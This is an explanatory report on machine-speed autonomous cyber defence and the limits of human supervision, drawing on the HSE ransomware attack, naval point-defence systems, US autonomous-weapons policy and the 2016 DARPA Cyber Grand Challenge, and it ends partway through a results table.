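# Machine-speed autonomous cyber defence and the limits of human supervision

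## What is machine-speed cyber defence?

Machine-speed cyber defence is the use of software to stop an intrusion into a computer network faster than a person could understand it and approve a response. The time available depends on the task. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid that may have to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds to keep the failure from spreading. In an office network, there may be a few minutes to respond. The software might block a connection, suspend an account, disconnect a computer or repair a flaw. It is usually called autonomous cyber defence when the software chooses and carries out such steps without a person approving each one in real time.

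The case for machine-speed defence starts from how little time defenders have. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. In the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one case data began to leave the network within four minutes of entry. An alert analyst can respond within 29 minutes, but nobody can read an alarm, think it over and act within 27 seconds. These figures are CrowdStrike's own, and the company has a commercial interest in them because it sells security software.

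Fast attacks are also old. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, points out that the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Hutchins concludes that vendors are selling AI against a problem that ordinary preventive measures already handle. His history is hard to dispute, but it doesn't strengthen the case for human approval, because nobody could have approved responses to Slammer one at a time either. AI adds speed in the parts of an attack that used to need a skilled person at a keyboard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its November 2026 advice on attacks built with "agentic offensive frameworks" *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which fits this reading.

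### How an intrusion unfolds

In most intrusions, attackers enter a network, spread through it, then steal data or do damage. The 2021 attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, followed this sequence. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a long review that the HSE's board commissioned afterwards, gives dates for each stage.

On 18 March a member of staff opened a malicious Excel file from an email, which installed malware on one workstation. Five days later the attacker made sure their access would survive a restart. On 31 March the workstation's antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but it was in monitor mode, so it recorded them and did not block them.

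Almost nothing happened for the next five weeks. On 7 May the attacker began to spread, using administrator accounts to reach the HSE's servers, and by 12 May was inside seven hospitals. Over the next day or so the attacker browsed folders, bundled files into archives and visited file-sharing sites. At about one in the morning on 14 May the attacker set off the ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that criminals can charge to unlock them. The first hospital's report reached the national service desk at 02:50. On a call that began at 05:10, staff decided to cut the network's connections.

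Cases like this only partly support the claim, often made about them, that humans are too slow. The attacker was in the network for eight weeks, and several alarms went off without anyone opening a proper investigation. A simple setting that blocked the tools on 31 March would have stopped those commands immediately, though the attacker might have come back another way. The last night is a better argument for machine speed, because the encryption began four hours before the people who could stop it started to respond.

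### Where a defence can act

The earliest opportunity for defence is to repair a flaw before an intruder uses it to get in. At Hospital A, as PwC's review calls it, the intruder probably got into the first machine through a known vulnerability that nobody had patched. Programs called cyber reasoning systems are designed to find flaws in other programs, prove that the flaws are real and write repairs, with no human help during the run.

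Once an intruder is inside, the defence has to tell hostile activity from harmless activity, such as a doctor logging in at an odd hour. Harmless activity mistaken for an attack is a false positive. After detecting the intruder, the defence has to contain the attack. Hospital A reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall, the filter between its network and the outside. Ireland's Department of Health, which was warned on 13 May, had new security software installed on most of its machines, and the software blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. Both organisations needed to act on the alarm the same day, but not within milliseconds.

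Recovery is the slow part. The attacker released a decryption key on 20 May, but the HSE still took until 21 September to restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

Containment can also do harm. When the HSE switched off its systems, it shut the attacker out but also cut off the people treating patients from patient records and laboratory systems, and many of them went back to pen and paper. In a post covered by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued that defensive actions are risky in general because they happen on the live system. A bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, whereas an attack that goes wrong may simply fail. He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which is not possible at machine speed.

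Defenders can also act outside the defended network, against the computers the intruder is using, and most of the legal problems start there.

### Fixed rules and systems that choose

Much cyber defence already runs without a person approving each action. For example, a login page that locks an account after three wrong passwords follows a fixed rule. Security teams combine such rules into playbooks, so that one alarm can trigger a series of steps. The software carries out these steps quickly, but a person chose them, perhaps months earlier.

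A system that chooses, by contrast, may respond differently to the same alarm on two occasions, because it takes the circumstances into account. It might suspend a suspicious account at night, but only demand a second proof of identity if the account belongs to a surgeon in the middle of an operation. Yazdinejad and colleagues draw the dividing line here, and for them the technique behind the software matters less than who or what holds the discretion. They describe three levels: playbooks that run at machine speed, adaptive systems with some flexibility inside tight constraints, and fully agentic systems that select their own responses. In July 2026 they still placed the last group at a conceptual or early stage.

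Marketers use the word "autonomous" more loosely. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argued in *Cybersecurity AI* that the industry confuses it with "automated", and proposed a scale from level 0 to level 5 to separate the two. He put the "autonomous" penetration testers of the time, programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses, at levels 3 to 4 because they still needed human oversight.

A shortage of time is a reason to let software act without human approval. It is often also used to justify letting software choose the action, but a fixed rule can be just as fast as a system that chooses, and often faster. Hutchins observes that WannaCry could infect hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". The reason to let software choose is that intruders do things no rule anticipated. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and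 Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, therefore looked for systems that adapt to unfamiliar conditions and compose their own courses of action. In June 2023 it found none in operational use.

Governments want autonomous cyber defence despite doubts about whether it is ready. Britain is building a national system called Cyber Shield, in which "red" agents will look for weaknesses and "blue" agents will defend against threats in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC envisages both kinds of agent working without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon, also of the NCSC, wrote in September 2026 that agentic defence was not ready for anyone to rely on.

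### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in automated cyber defence. Consider software that can disconnect computers in a hospital. With a person in the loop, it must wait for an analyst's approval before disconnecting a computer. With a person on the loop, it disconnects the computer at once while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. With people out of the loop, nobody is involved while it runs.

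These labels fit actions better than they fit products. The same package may delete a known virus out of the loop but ask permission before it touches a server. Denning and Strawser note in *Active Cyber Defense* that people write the signatures most antivirus tools use and configure the responses, after which detection and the first reaction run automatically. A system can therefore act out of the loop and still be under human control. An accountable person can set limits in advance within which the system may act without asking. CSET's version of autonomous defence has such limits, along with operators who can redirect the system or shut it down.

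Many navies already let a ship's point defence, the short-range weapons that destroy incoming missiles, engage targets while a person on the loop supervises without approving each shot. Denning and Strawser borrow heavily from air defence, but they are less permissive about automation than the analogy might suggest. They accept that an automatic block that saves a power generator is better than a manual one that arrives too late. But they would forbid automation that brings too great a risk of impermissible harm, even if the defence then becomes useless.

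### Passive and active defence

Here, passive defence means acting only inside the defended network and active defence means acting outside it, but definitions vary. Denning and Strawser call any direct action against a specific threat active, including a block at one's own firewall, and then separate internal effects from external ones. In its glossary entry *Active defence*, the Australian government distinguishes the term from both passive defence and offensive operations, and warns against using it as a synonym for hacking back. The edge of the network is the important boundary when deciding what software may do unasked, because the machines beyond it belong to somebody else.

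Defenders can act on other people's computers without attacking them. In April 2011 the FBI, the US Department of Justice and a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, took down Coreflood, a network of more than two million infected computers that criminals used to steal passwords. A court order let the consortium replace the criminals' command servers with its own. When an infected computer connected for instructions, the new server sent a command that stopped the malware. The computers' owners had not consented, but the command stopped nothing else. The government left the dormant code in place, partly because removing it might have damaged the computers. Software sent the stop commands automatically, but only after people had studied the malware and gone to court.

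Hack-back, a narrower category, means breaking into or disrupting the computers from which an intrusion appears to come. Aspen Digital's *So you want to hack back* includes break-ins that only gather evidence about the attacker. Denning and Strawser point out that most attacks pass through machines that attackers have already hijacked, so the apparent source may be another victim. Attribution, working out which machine, person or state is behind an operation, can go wrong even when the defender's own servers are involved. On 13 May 2021, hours before the ransomware ran, HSE staff investigated suspicious traffic between their servers and Hospital A and concluded that it had started at the hospital, when it had actually started at the HSE.

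### A hospital and a rented server

In a hypothetical case, an intruder has stolen a nurse's password and is moving from one computer to the next in a hospital network. The intruder's commands come from a server in another country, and uninvolved customers of the same hosting company also rent space on that server. The hospital's software has little information beyond an internet address. It could do any of the following.

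| Response action | Where it acts | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the nurse's account | Inside | One nurse cannot log in |
| Isolate one computer | Inside | A ward loses a workstation, or a device a patient depends on |
| Divert the intruder to a decoy machine | Inside | A genuine user lands in a fake system |
| Block the server's address at the firewall | Inside | The hospital loses contact with innocent customers at that address |
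| Disconnect the whole hospital from the internet | Inside | Staff lose every outside service they use |
| Ask the hosting company to cut the intruder off | Outside, with the owner's consent | The company may cut off the wrong customer |
| Break into the server to collect evidence | Outside, without consent | The hospital has intruded on a third party |
| Disable the server | Outside, without consent | Every customer on it goes offline |

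The actions are ordered roughly by their distance from the hospital's own network, not by how much harm they could do. Disconnecting the hospital takes place entirely inside that network but could hurt more patients than copying a log file from a machine abroad. The NCSC's framework for judging the risk of automation, which Martin summarises, considers reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suspending one account does well on nearly all of these factors, and anyone on the help desk can undo it. Disabling the server does badly, especially on predictability, because the hospital doesn't know who else uses it. Another customer could be running something on it that keeps people alive. Carnegie Endowment (2018) raised the same worry about striking a hacker on a third party's network. Denning and Strawser hold that an action may be impermissible if nobody can reasonably estimate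 how far its effects will go.

Disabling the server may not stop the intruder, who can rent another one and still has the nurse's password. Denning and Strawser argue that hacking back is seldom necessary for purely defensive purposes, since a defender can block the traffic, remove the malware and fix the flaw on its own network. CSET also left action beyond the defended network out of its vision. But if a hospital only blocks attacks, the intruder can still use the server against other hospitals, so hacking back remains tempting.

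At three in the morning, the intruder may be seconds from reaching the next machine. The hospital must decide whether its software may take any of these actions before a person approves them, and how far beyond the hospital's own network the software may act.

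## What is the point-defence exception, and why is it accepted?

Navies faced a version of the hospital's problem decades ago. A missile that flies just above the waves can leave a crew less than a minute and a half between first radar contact and impact, and the last layer of defence may have five seconds. Navies therefore let point-defence weapons fire automatically under human supervision, a practice this report calls the point-defence exception. It is much older than the current interest in AI, since the US Navy took the Phalanx gun to sea in 1980.

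### The time a ship has

The crew has little time mostly because a ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon. The distance at which this happens, in kilometres, is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 3 metres, the distance is about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 85 seconds, and a supersonic one at 800 metres per second takes about 32. The crew cannot use all of this time, because the ship's own missile needs some of it to reach the target. A gun that opens fire at 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one.

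Sailors have died because such a gun was not ready to fire. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, and the attack killed 37 of the crew. Nobody could have approved shots one at a time once the missiles were in the air, but the crew had known about the jet well before it fired and could have readied the gun. The HSE's staff similarly had weeks of alarms before the night of the ransomware attack.

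### How Aegis and Phalanx work

Aegis is the combat system used on American cruisers and destroyers and by several allied navies. It links a radar, computers and missiles. The radar steers its beams electronically across the whole sky, and the computers keep a running record, called a "track", of each object's position, course, speed and height.

Identifying the object is harder. The ship transmits a coded radio query that the transponders of friendly aircraft answer automatically, and the crew checks the track against civilian air routes and any radar signals the object emits. Operators see each track as a symbol on a screen, marked friendly, hostile or unknown, and they can change the mark.

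The captain and crew choose settings in advance that determine how the system responds. They enter if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, based on factors such as a track's speed, height, range and identity. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the American policy on autonomous weapons, describes the settings in *Army of None* (2018). In most of them, somebody must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic, Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that fits the rules unless somebody stops it. The crew can break off an engagement, and a single key-operated switch blocks every launch.

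In its most automatic setting, Aegis is more like a security team's playbook than a system that composes its own response. Its missiles can reach far beyond the ship, so the exception properly covers Aegis only when it is used for close self-defence.

Phalanx is a simpler system, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars that can complete an engagement without help from the rest of the ship. A search radar finds an object, and a computer uses its speed and course to check whether it threatens the ship. If it does, a second radar tracks the target while the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. This radar also tracks the bullets, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim during the burst. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search resumes.

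A panel shows the operator the gun's status and the target's movement. The operator decides beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself or must wait for a button press, and can order it to hold fire. With five seconds to spare, the operator can stop the gun but can hardly check the target. Phalanx does not query transponders either, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of its way. The crew exercises most of its control by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and what to allow near it.

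In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. Phalanx guns have also hit friendly ships and aircraft. During the 1991 Gulf War the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metallised material that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds struck the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target, after an officer gave the firing order too early. Nobody died in either accident.

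### USS Vincennes, 1988

In the worst disaster involving Aegis, a human decided to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But people in the control room reported that it was descending towards them and speeding up. One operator linked it to a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a different aircraft. The crew called the airliner on distress frequencies and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers believed a fighter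 was attacking his ship and authorised the launch.

The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and fixation on the expected threat may have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data. The display design was also partly at fault, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show whether a track was climbing or descending. Somebody had to work that out from changing numbers on a small display, and the investigation recommended looking at a better way to show it. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft harmless.

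Vincennes is evidence against the common assumption that a person's approval makes an engagement safe. The captain was in the loop and had several minutes, far more than a Phalanx operator gets. Some people also cite the case as a reason to trust the computer, since it had the right altitude. That argument is weaker, because automatic rules that covered any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship might have killed the same passengers.

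### Patriot, 2003

Automation contributed more to the Patriot losses. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, so a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder did not send a reply identifying it as friendly, probably because of a fault. The battery also lacked the communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the sky. The crew had about a minute to act, and they launched, as they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A person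 was formally in the loop, but the crew had no good way to check the classification they were acting on.

The second loss, on 2 April, came closer to an automatic firing. After the Tornado, commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. In Scharre's account, a battery then picked up what looked like a ballistic missile, but the track was false, probably caused by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, not realising that this would fire the missiles. People had put the system in its automatic firing mode, so it fired at the false target once the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit an American F/A-18.

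A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot in 2005. It blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between batteries and the rest of the air defence, and largely automatic operation, which had made sense for the mass missile attack that Patriot's designers expected. In 2003 Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very small error rate was likely to get somebody killed. The task force wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions.

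These cases show that how cluttered an area is depends on who is using it that day, which complicates the distinction many writers on autonomous weapons draw between cluttered and uncluttered areas. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground. He is right that a city street is worse. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on what his snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all indicated was the enemy, and two Rangers were wounded. But the airspace in these cases was cluttered too, with many friendly jets over Kuwait and an airliner over Hormuz.

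### The American rule

The main written version of the exception is in US Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Such weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

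On paper, the exception exempts point defence only from this senior review. The other duties still apply, including testing, training, a legal review and the general requirement that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a person in the loop, and the right level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

The exemption in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was narrow. The 2023 version that replaced it widened the exemption in several ways.

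| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A person supervises | An operator supervises and can end an engagement |
| Targets | Anything except people | "Materiel targets", meaning equipment |
| What the weapon may defend | Installations and platforms with people in them | The same, plus uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations |
| Where the weapon may be | At the installation or on board the platform | Also elsewhere, if a network connects it to what it defends |
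| Type of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same for sites and platforms with people, but no such limit for uncrewed vehicles |

A saturation attack has too many missiles for the crew to handle one by one. The network clause probably reflects how navies already fight, with one ship shooting to protect another. The clause on uncrewed vehicles is a bigger change because it omits the words "local defense" and doesn't require time pressure. Its conditions are looser even though the original argument for haste is weaker for a drone boat, which has nobody on board to save.

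The directive does not cover cyber, though people who cite it in discussions of cyber defence often miss this. The 2012 version excluded "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion neither permits nor bans military cyber tools. They do not need the directive's senior review, but the approval it gives to point defence does not extend to them.

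A less famous exemption may be a closer parallel to cyber defence than Aegis. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are also exempt from the senior review if they follow the Pentagon's separate rules on non-lethal weapons. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, which would include jamming the radio link that guides a drone. The Department of Defense dropped the example in 2023 but kept the exemption. It does not require an operator's supervision, an attack already under way or a location close to what the weapon defends. The exemption is justified mainly by the lower expected harm, which is roughly the argument for letting software block a connection without human approval. The comparison is limited because a server that loses its data stays broken after the software stops, whereas jamming usually has no effect once somebody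 turns the jammer off.

### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and required a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this. The memorandum contains no instruction about point defence, but it requires AI systems in national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

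Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded hastily. The Patriot record shows that the risk of friendly fire is real, and the Phalanx that fired at chaff shows that a little manipulation can be enough to make a system misfire.

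Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wanted the directive's definitions updated rather than replaced. CSIS wanted a broader definition that would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring more targeting software under the directive but would not by itself end the exclusion of cyber.

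The outcome of the order is hard to establish from outside the Pentagon. In *Winning by the Rules*, written on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the directive's senior review as the procedure in force and revision as one of the remedies under debate. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to American policy.

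### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without creating a separate category for defensive systems. Their working description covers weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks, including a Phalanx in automatic mode. Most proposals would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest, so they would not ban guns like the Phalanx.

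Whether proposed rules on autonomous weapons would allow point defence depends on their details. In 2018 China proposed concentrating on weapons that have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after they start. This would exclude any gun with a hold-fire button. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, recommended in 2021 a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, area, duration and scale, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. Navies could keep Phalanx under the ICRC's rules, and already operate it in much that way.

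These talks have mostly left out cyber tools. The guiding principles that governments adopted in 2019 treat hacking mainly as a danger that a weapon's designers should guard against. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research had argued in 2017 that this view was too narrow, because software can also select and damage a target without a person, and governments would miss the connection if they discussed only physical machines. Governments have practical reasons for leaving cyber out. The convention deals with conventional weapons, the talks concern lethal ones, and the UN has a separate process on how states behave in cyberspace. The United States also excludes cyber tools from its own directive. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that neither set of rules on autonomous weapons covers what a defender's software may do on its own.

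The latest conference, in November 2026, left open how to treat defensive systems and whether to include cyber. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

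### Conditions that justify the exception

No official text lists all the reasons for accepting automatic point defence, but the American directive and the ICRC's recommendations give most of them. The accidents show why each one matters. The case depends on all six conditions together, because the need for speed alone would justify almost any automatic weapon.

1. There is too little time for a person to approve each engagement. The shortage has to come from the attack itself, as it does when a missile crosses the horizon 30 seconds away. If the crew could have gained time by preparing earlier or linking up with other radars, that is a reason to do so first.

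2. The targets belong to a narrow class that sensors can recognise. Few harmless things fly at a warship just above the water at 300 metres per second. The Patriot's class of anti-radiation missiles was broad enough to take in a Tornado, and an enemy who knows the criteria can try to imitate or avoid them.

3. The weapon acts within a bounded area and for a bounded period. Phalanx reaches a mile or so, and a captain can confine automatic mode to the hours when an attack is likely. These bounds also let other people stay out of the way. The 2023 directive loosens this condition by allowing the weapon to sit far from what it protects.

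4. The weapon engages objects and not people. An incoming missile has nobody on board, so destroying it by mistake usually costs little. An airliner is also an object, however, which means that this condition protects people only if the weapon can reliably tell the two apart.

5. People have tested the system in conditions like those in which they will use it, and test it again after changes. Patriot's designers prepared for many missiles and few friendly aircraft, and its crews met the reverse. The directive requires new tests when the software changes, which is harder for systems that learn from data. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes in training can shift such a system's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next.

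6. A supervisor can stop the system before it does unacceptable damage. The Department of Defense builds this into its definition of a supervised weapon, and includes stopping it when it malfunctions. A hold-fire button meets the condition only if the person beside it can tell that something is wrong and has time to press it. With Phalanx that will often be too late for the first burst, so the supervisor mainly prevents a second mistake, and the other five conditions have to prevent the first.

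## What did the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge show?

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest in which seven computers attacked and defended software for most of a day without human help. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced it in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It was the first public contest between such machines, which are called cyber reasoning systems. Their skill at finding flaws looks modest now, and a later contest, which *SoK* (2026) calls a "spiritual successor", moved on to open-source software. The 2016 results are still useful as evidence about repairs, because five of the seven finalists lost more points by defending their programs than they saved.

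### An arena with a referee

More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final through a qualifying round. In the final, each team's machine ran on its own bank of servers, on a network with no outside connection. DARPA expanded its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013) over three years into the contest's rulebook, and an entry from May 2016 required every round of the final to run autonomously, so no humans were in the loop at any point.

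The machines received identical copies of small network programs, which DARPA's authors had written for the contest with at least one deliberate flaw in each. They got the binary code that a processor runs but not the source code that programmers write. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest. DECREE could do only seven things for a program, such as send data or supply a random number, and programs could not store files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the account by the group whose machine came third, credits this simplicity more than anything else with making the contest possible.

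According to DARPA's brochure for the final, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, all traffic passed through a referee. The referee sent each program thousands of ordinary requests to check that it still worked, and mixed the machines' attacks on one another in with those requests. Every machine could also download its rivals' patches and look for holes in them. The final lasted 96 rounds of at least four minutes each.

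### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

The machines relied on two methods for finding flaws. The first was fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes a system that could try about a million inputs an hour in a single process. A good fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches and keeps the inputs that reach new parts.

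One example is a program that asks for a player's name, gives the player a maze to solve, and crashes at the high-score screen if the name is too long. Random changes to the input soon produce a long name, but the program crashes only if the player also gets through the maze. The system saves each input that gets further into the maze and later combines a solution with a long name. It can therefore reach the crash without any built-in knowledge of mazes.

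Fuzzing does badly when a program requires an exact value. If the program continues only when a four-byte number is correct, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Symbolic execution handles this case by treating the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It follows the code and records the condition at each branch, and a solver then finds an input that satisfies the conditions. If the program checks that 3x + 7 = 100, the solver returns x = 31. But each branch can double the number of paths to consider, and 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion.

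Most of the progress came from combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, explored programs with a fuzzer and used symbolic execution only on the paths the fuzzer had marked as interesting, to find a way past the next check. Mayhem, the eventual winner, worked similarly. Its builder David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who runs ForAllSecure, reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. However, the fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution had brought it to the right part of the program.

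### From a crash to an attack and a patch

To capture a "flag", a machine had to prove that an attacker could use a flaw in a rival's program, which a crash alone does not show. DARPA accepted two kinds of proof. The first was to crash the program while controlling one register and the instruction pointer, which tells the processor what to run next. This represented taking over a computer. The second was to read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data, which represented theft.

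Patching was awkward without source code. Mechanical Phish first tried to translate the whole program back into assembly language, insert its changes and rebuild it. If that failed, it overwrote an instruction with a jump to added code, which was slower. A targeted patch might check a memory address just before the instruction that had crashed. Generic hardening didn't require finding the flaw. For example, a machine could encrypt the stored addresses that a program returns to after a subroutine, so an attacker who overwrote one could not predict where the program would go.

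Mayhem made several candidate patches for each program, replayed tests it had generated, and calculated whether any patch was worth installing. Machines could also use the same discoveries to attack, because a crash in a machine's own copy of a program was the start of an exploit against its six rivals. Jack Davidson, one of the leaders of the second-placed team, reports in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* that the team's machine, Xandra, spent 80% of its computing resources on offence and 10% on defence.

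### The price of a patch

The designers of the scoring explain it in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). For each program in each round of the final, a machine earned:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the program still worked. It was the lower of two marks, one for correct answers to the referee's requests and one for performance. The performance mark depended on the largest of the added processor time, memory, elapsed time and a quarter of the added file size, though the first 5% was not penalised. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of rivals whose copies the machine exploited. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, so it scored zero for that round.

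Suppose that a program stays in play for 15 rounds and the machine never uses it to attack anyone.

| What happens | Points over 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| No patch, and nobody exploits the program | 3,000 |
| A perfect patch, and nobody exploits it | 2,800 |
| A patch that cuts availability to 0.9, and nobody exploits it | 2,520 |
| No patch, and a rival exploits it in every round | 1,500 |
| A patch that cuts availability to 0.5, and nobody exploits it | 1,400 |

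Under the contest's scoring, a patch that halved availability was worse than a flaw exploited in every round. Even a perfect patch, installed in advance, had to prevent two rounds of successful attacks to offset the penalty for installing it. Price and colleagues chose a heavy penalty for downtime because real organisations rarely tolerate it. But the scoring was DARPA's choice, and a hospital might weigh stolen records against a dead server quite differently.

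The rule was hard to apply fairly to such tiny programs, because a single added page of memory could reduce availability to zero. So DARPA padded the programs with a PDF file and a pointless calculation. Some teams discovered the padding, removed it and used the space for their defences.

### The qualifying round

On 3 June 2015 the teams' machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Scoring was stricter about defence than in the final, because a patch earned nothing unless it blocked at least one attack written by the program's authors.

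Cyberdyne, a machine built by the security company Trail of Bits, placed ninth in the qualifying round, and only the top seven advanced to the final. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that Cyberdyne found vulnerabilities in 65 programs and successfully patched 94. By the company's own measurements it had scored 106, enough for second place, but its official score was 21.36.

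Slow patches caused most of the damage. The machine guarded every memory access that it couldn't prove safe, which also fixed flaws it hadn't found. The company thought its patches used too much memory, so it reduced memory use in a way that increased processor time. In the company's own tests, its worst-performing patching method had added a median of 33% to processor time, but the official median was 76%. Of the 94 patched programs, 30 had also lost some of their functions and eight did not work at all.

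DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could game them, and Price and colleagues later accepted that this had misled some teams. Trail of Bits could have checked its patches at two practice events, but didn't have them fully working until after the second. Its machine then spent 24 hours producing patches that it rated as good because it was measuring the wrong thing, and more speed would not have changed that.

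### How Mayhem won while idle

The final scores below match DARPA's round-by-round data. The flag counts come from Team Shellphish. The last column gives Davidson's estimate of each machine's net gain or loss from defending, which is what it saved by patching exploited programs minus what it lost by patching programs that nobody exploited.

| Machine (team) | Final score | Flags captured | Net effect of defending |
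|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | +8,372 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 | −10,429 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | −17,197 |
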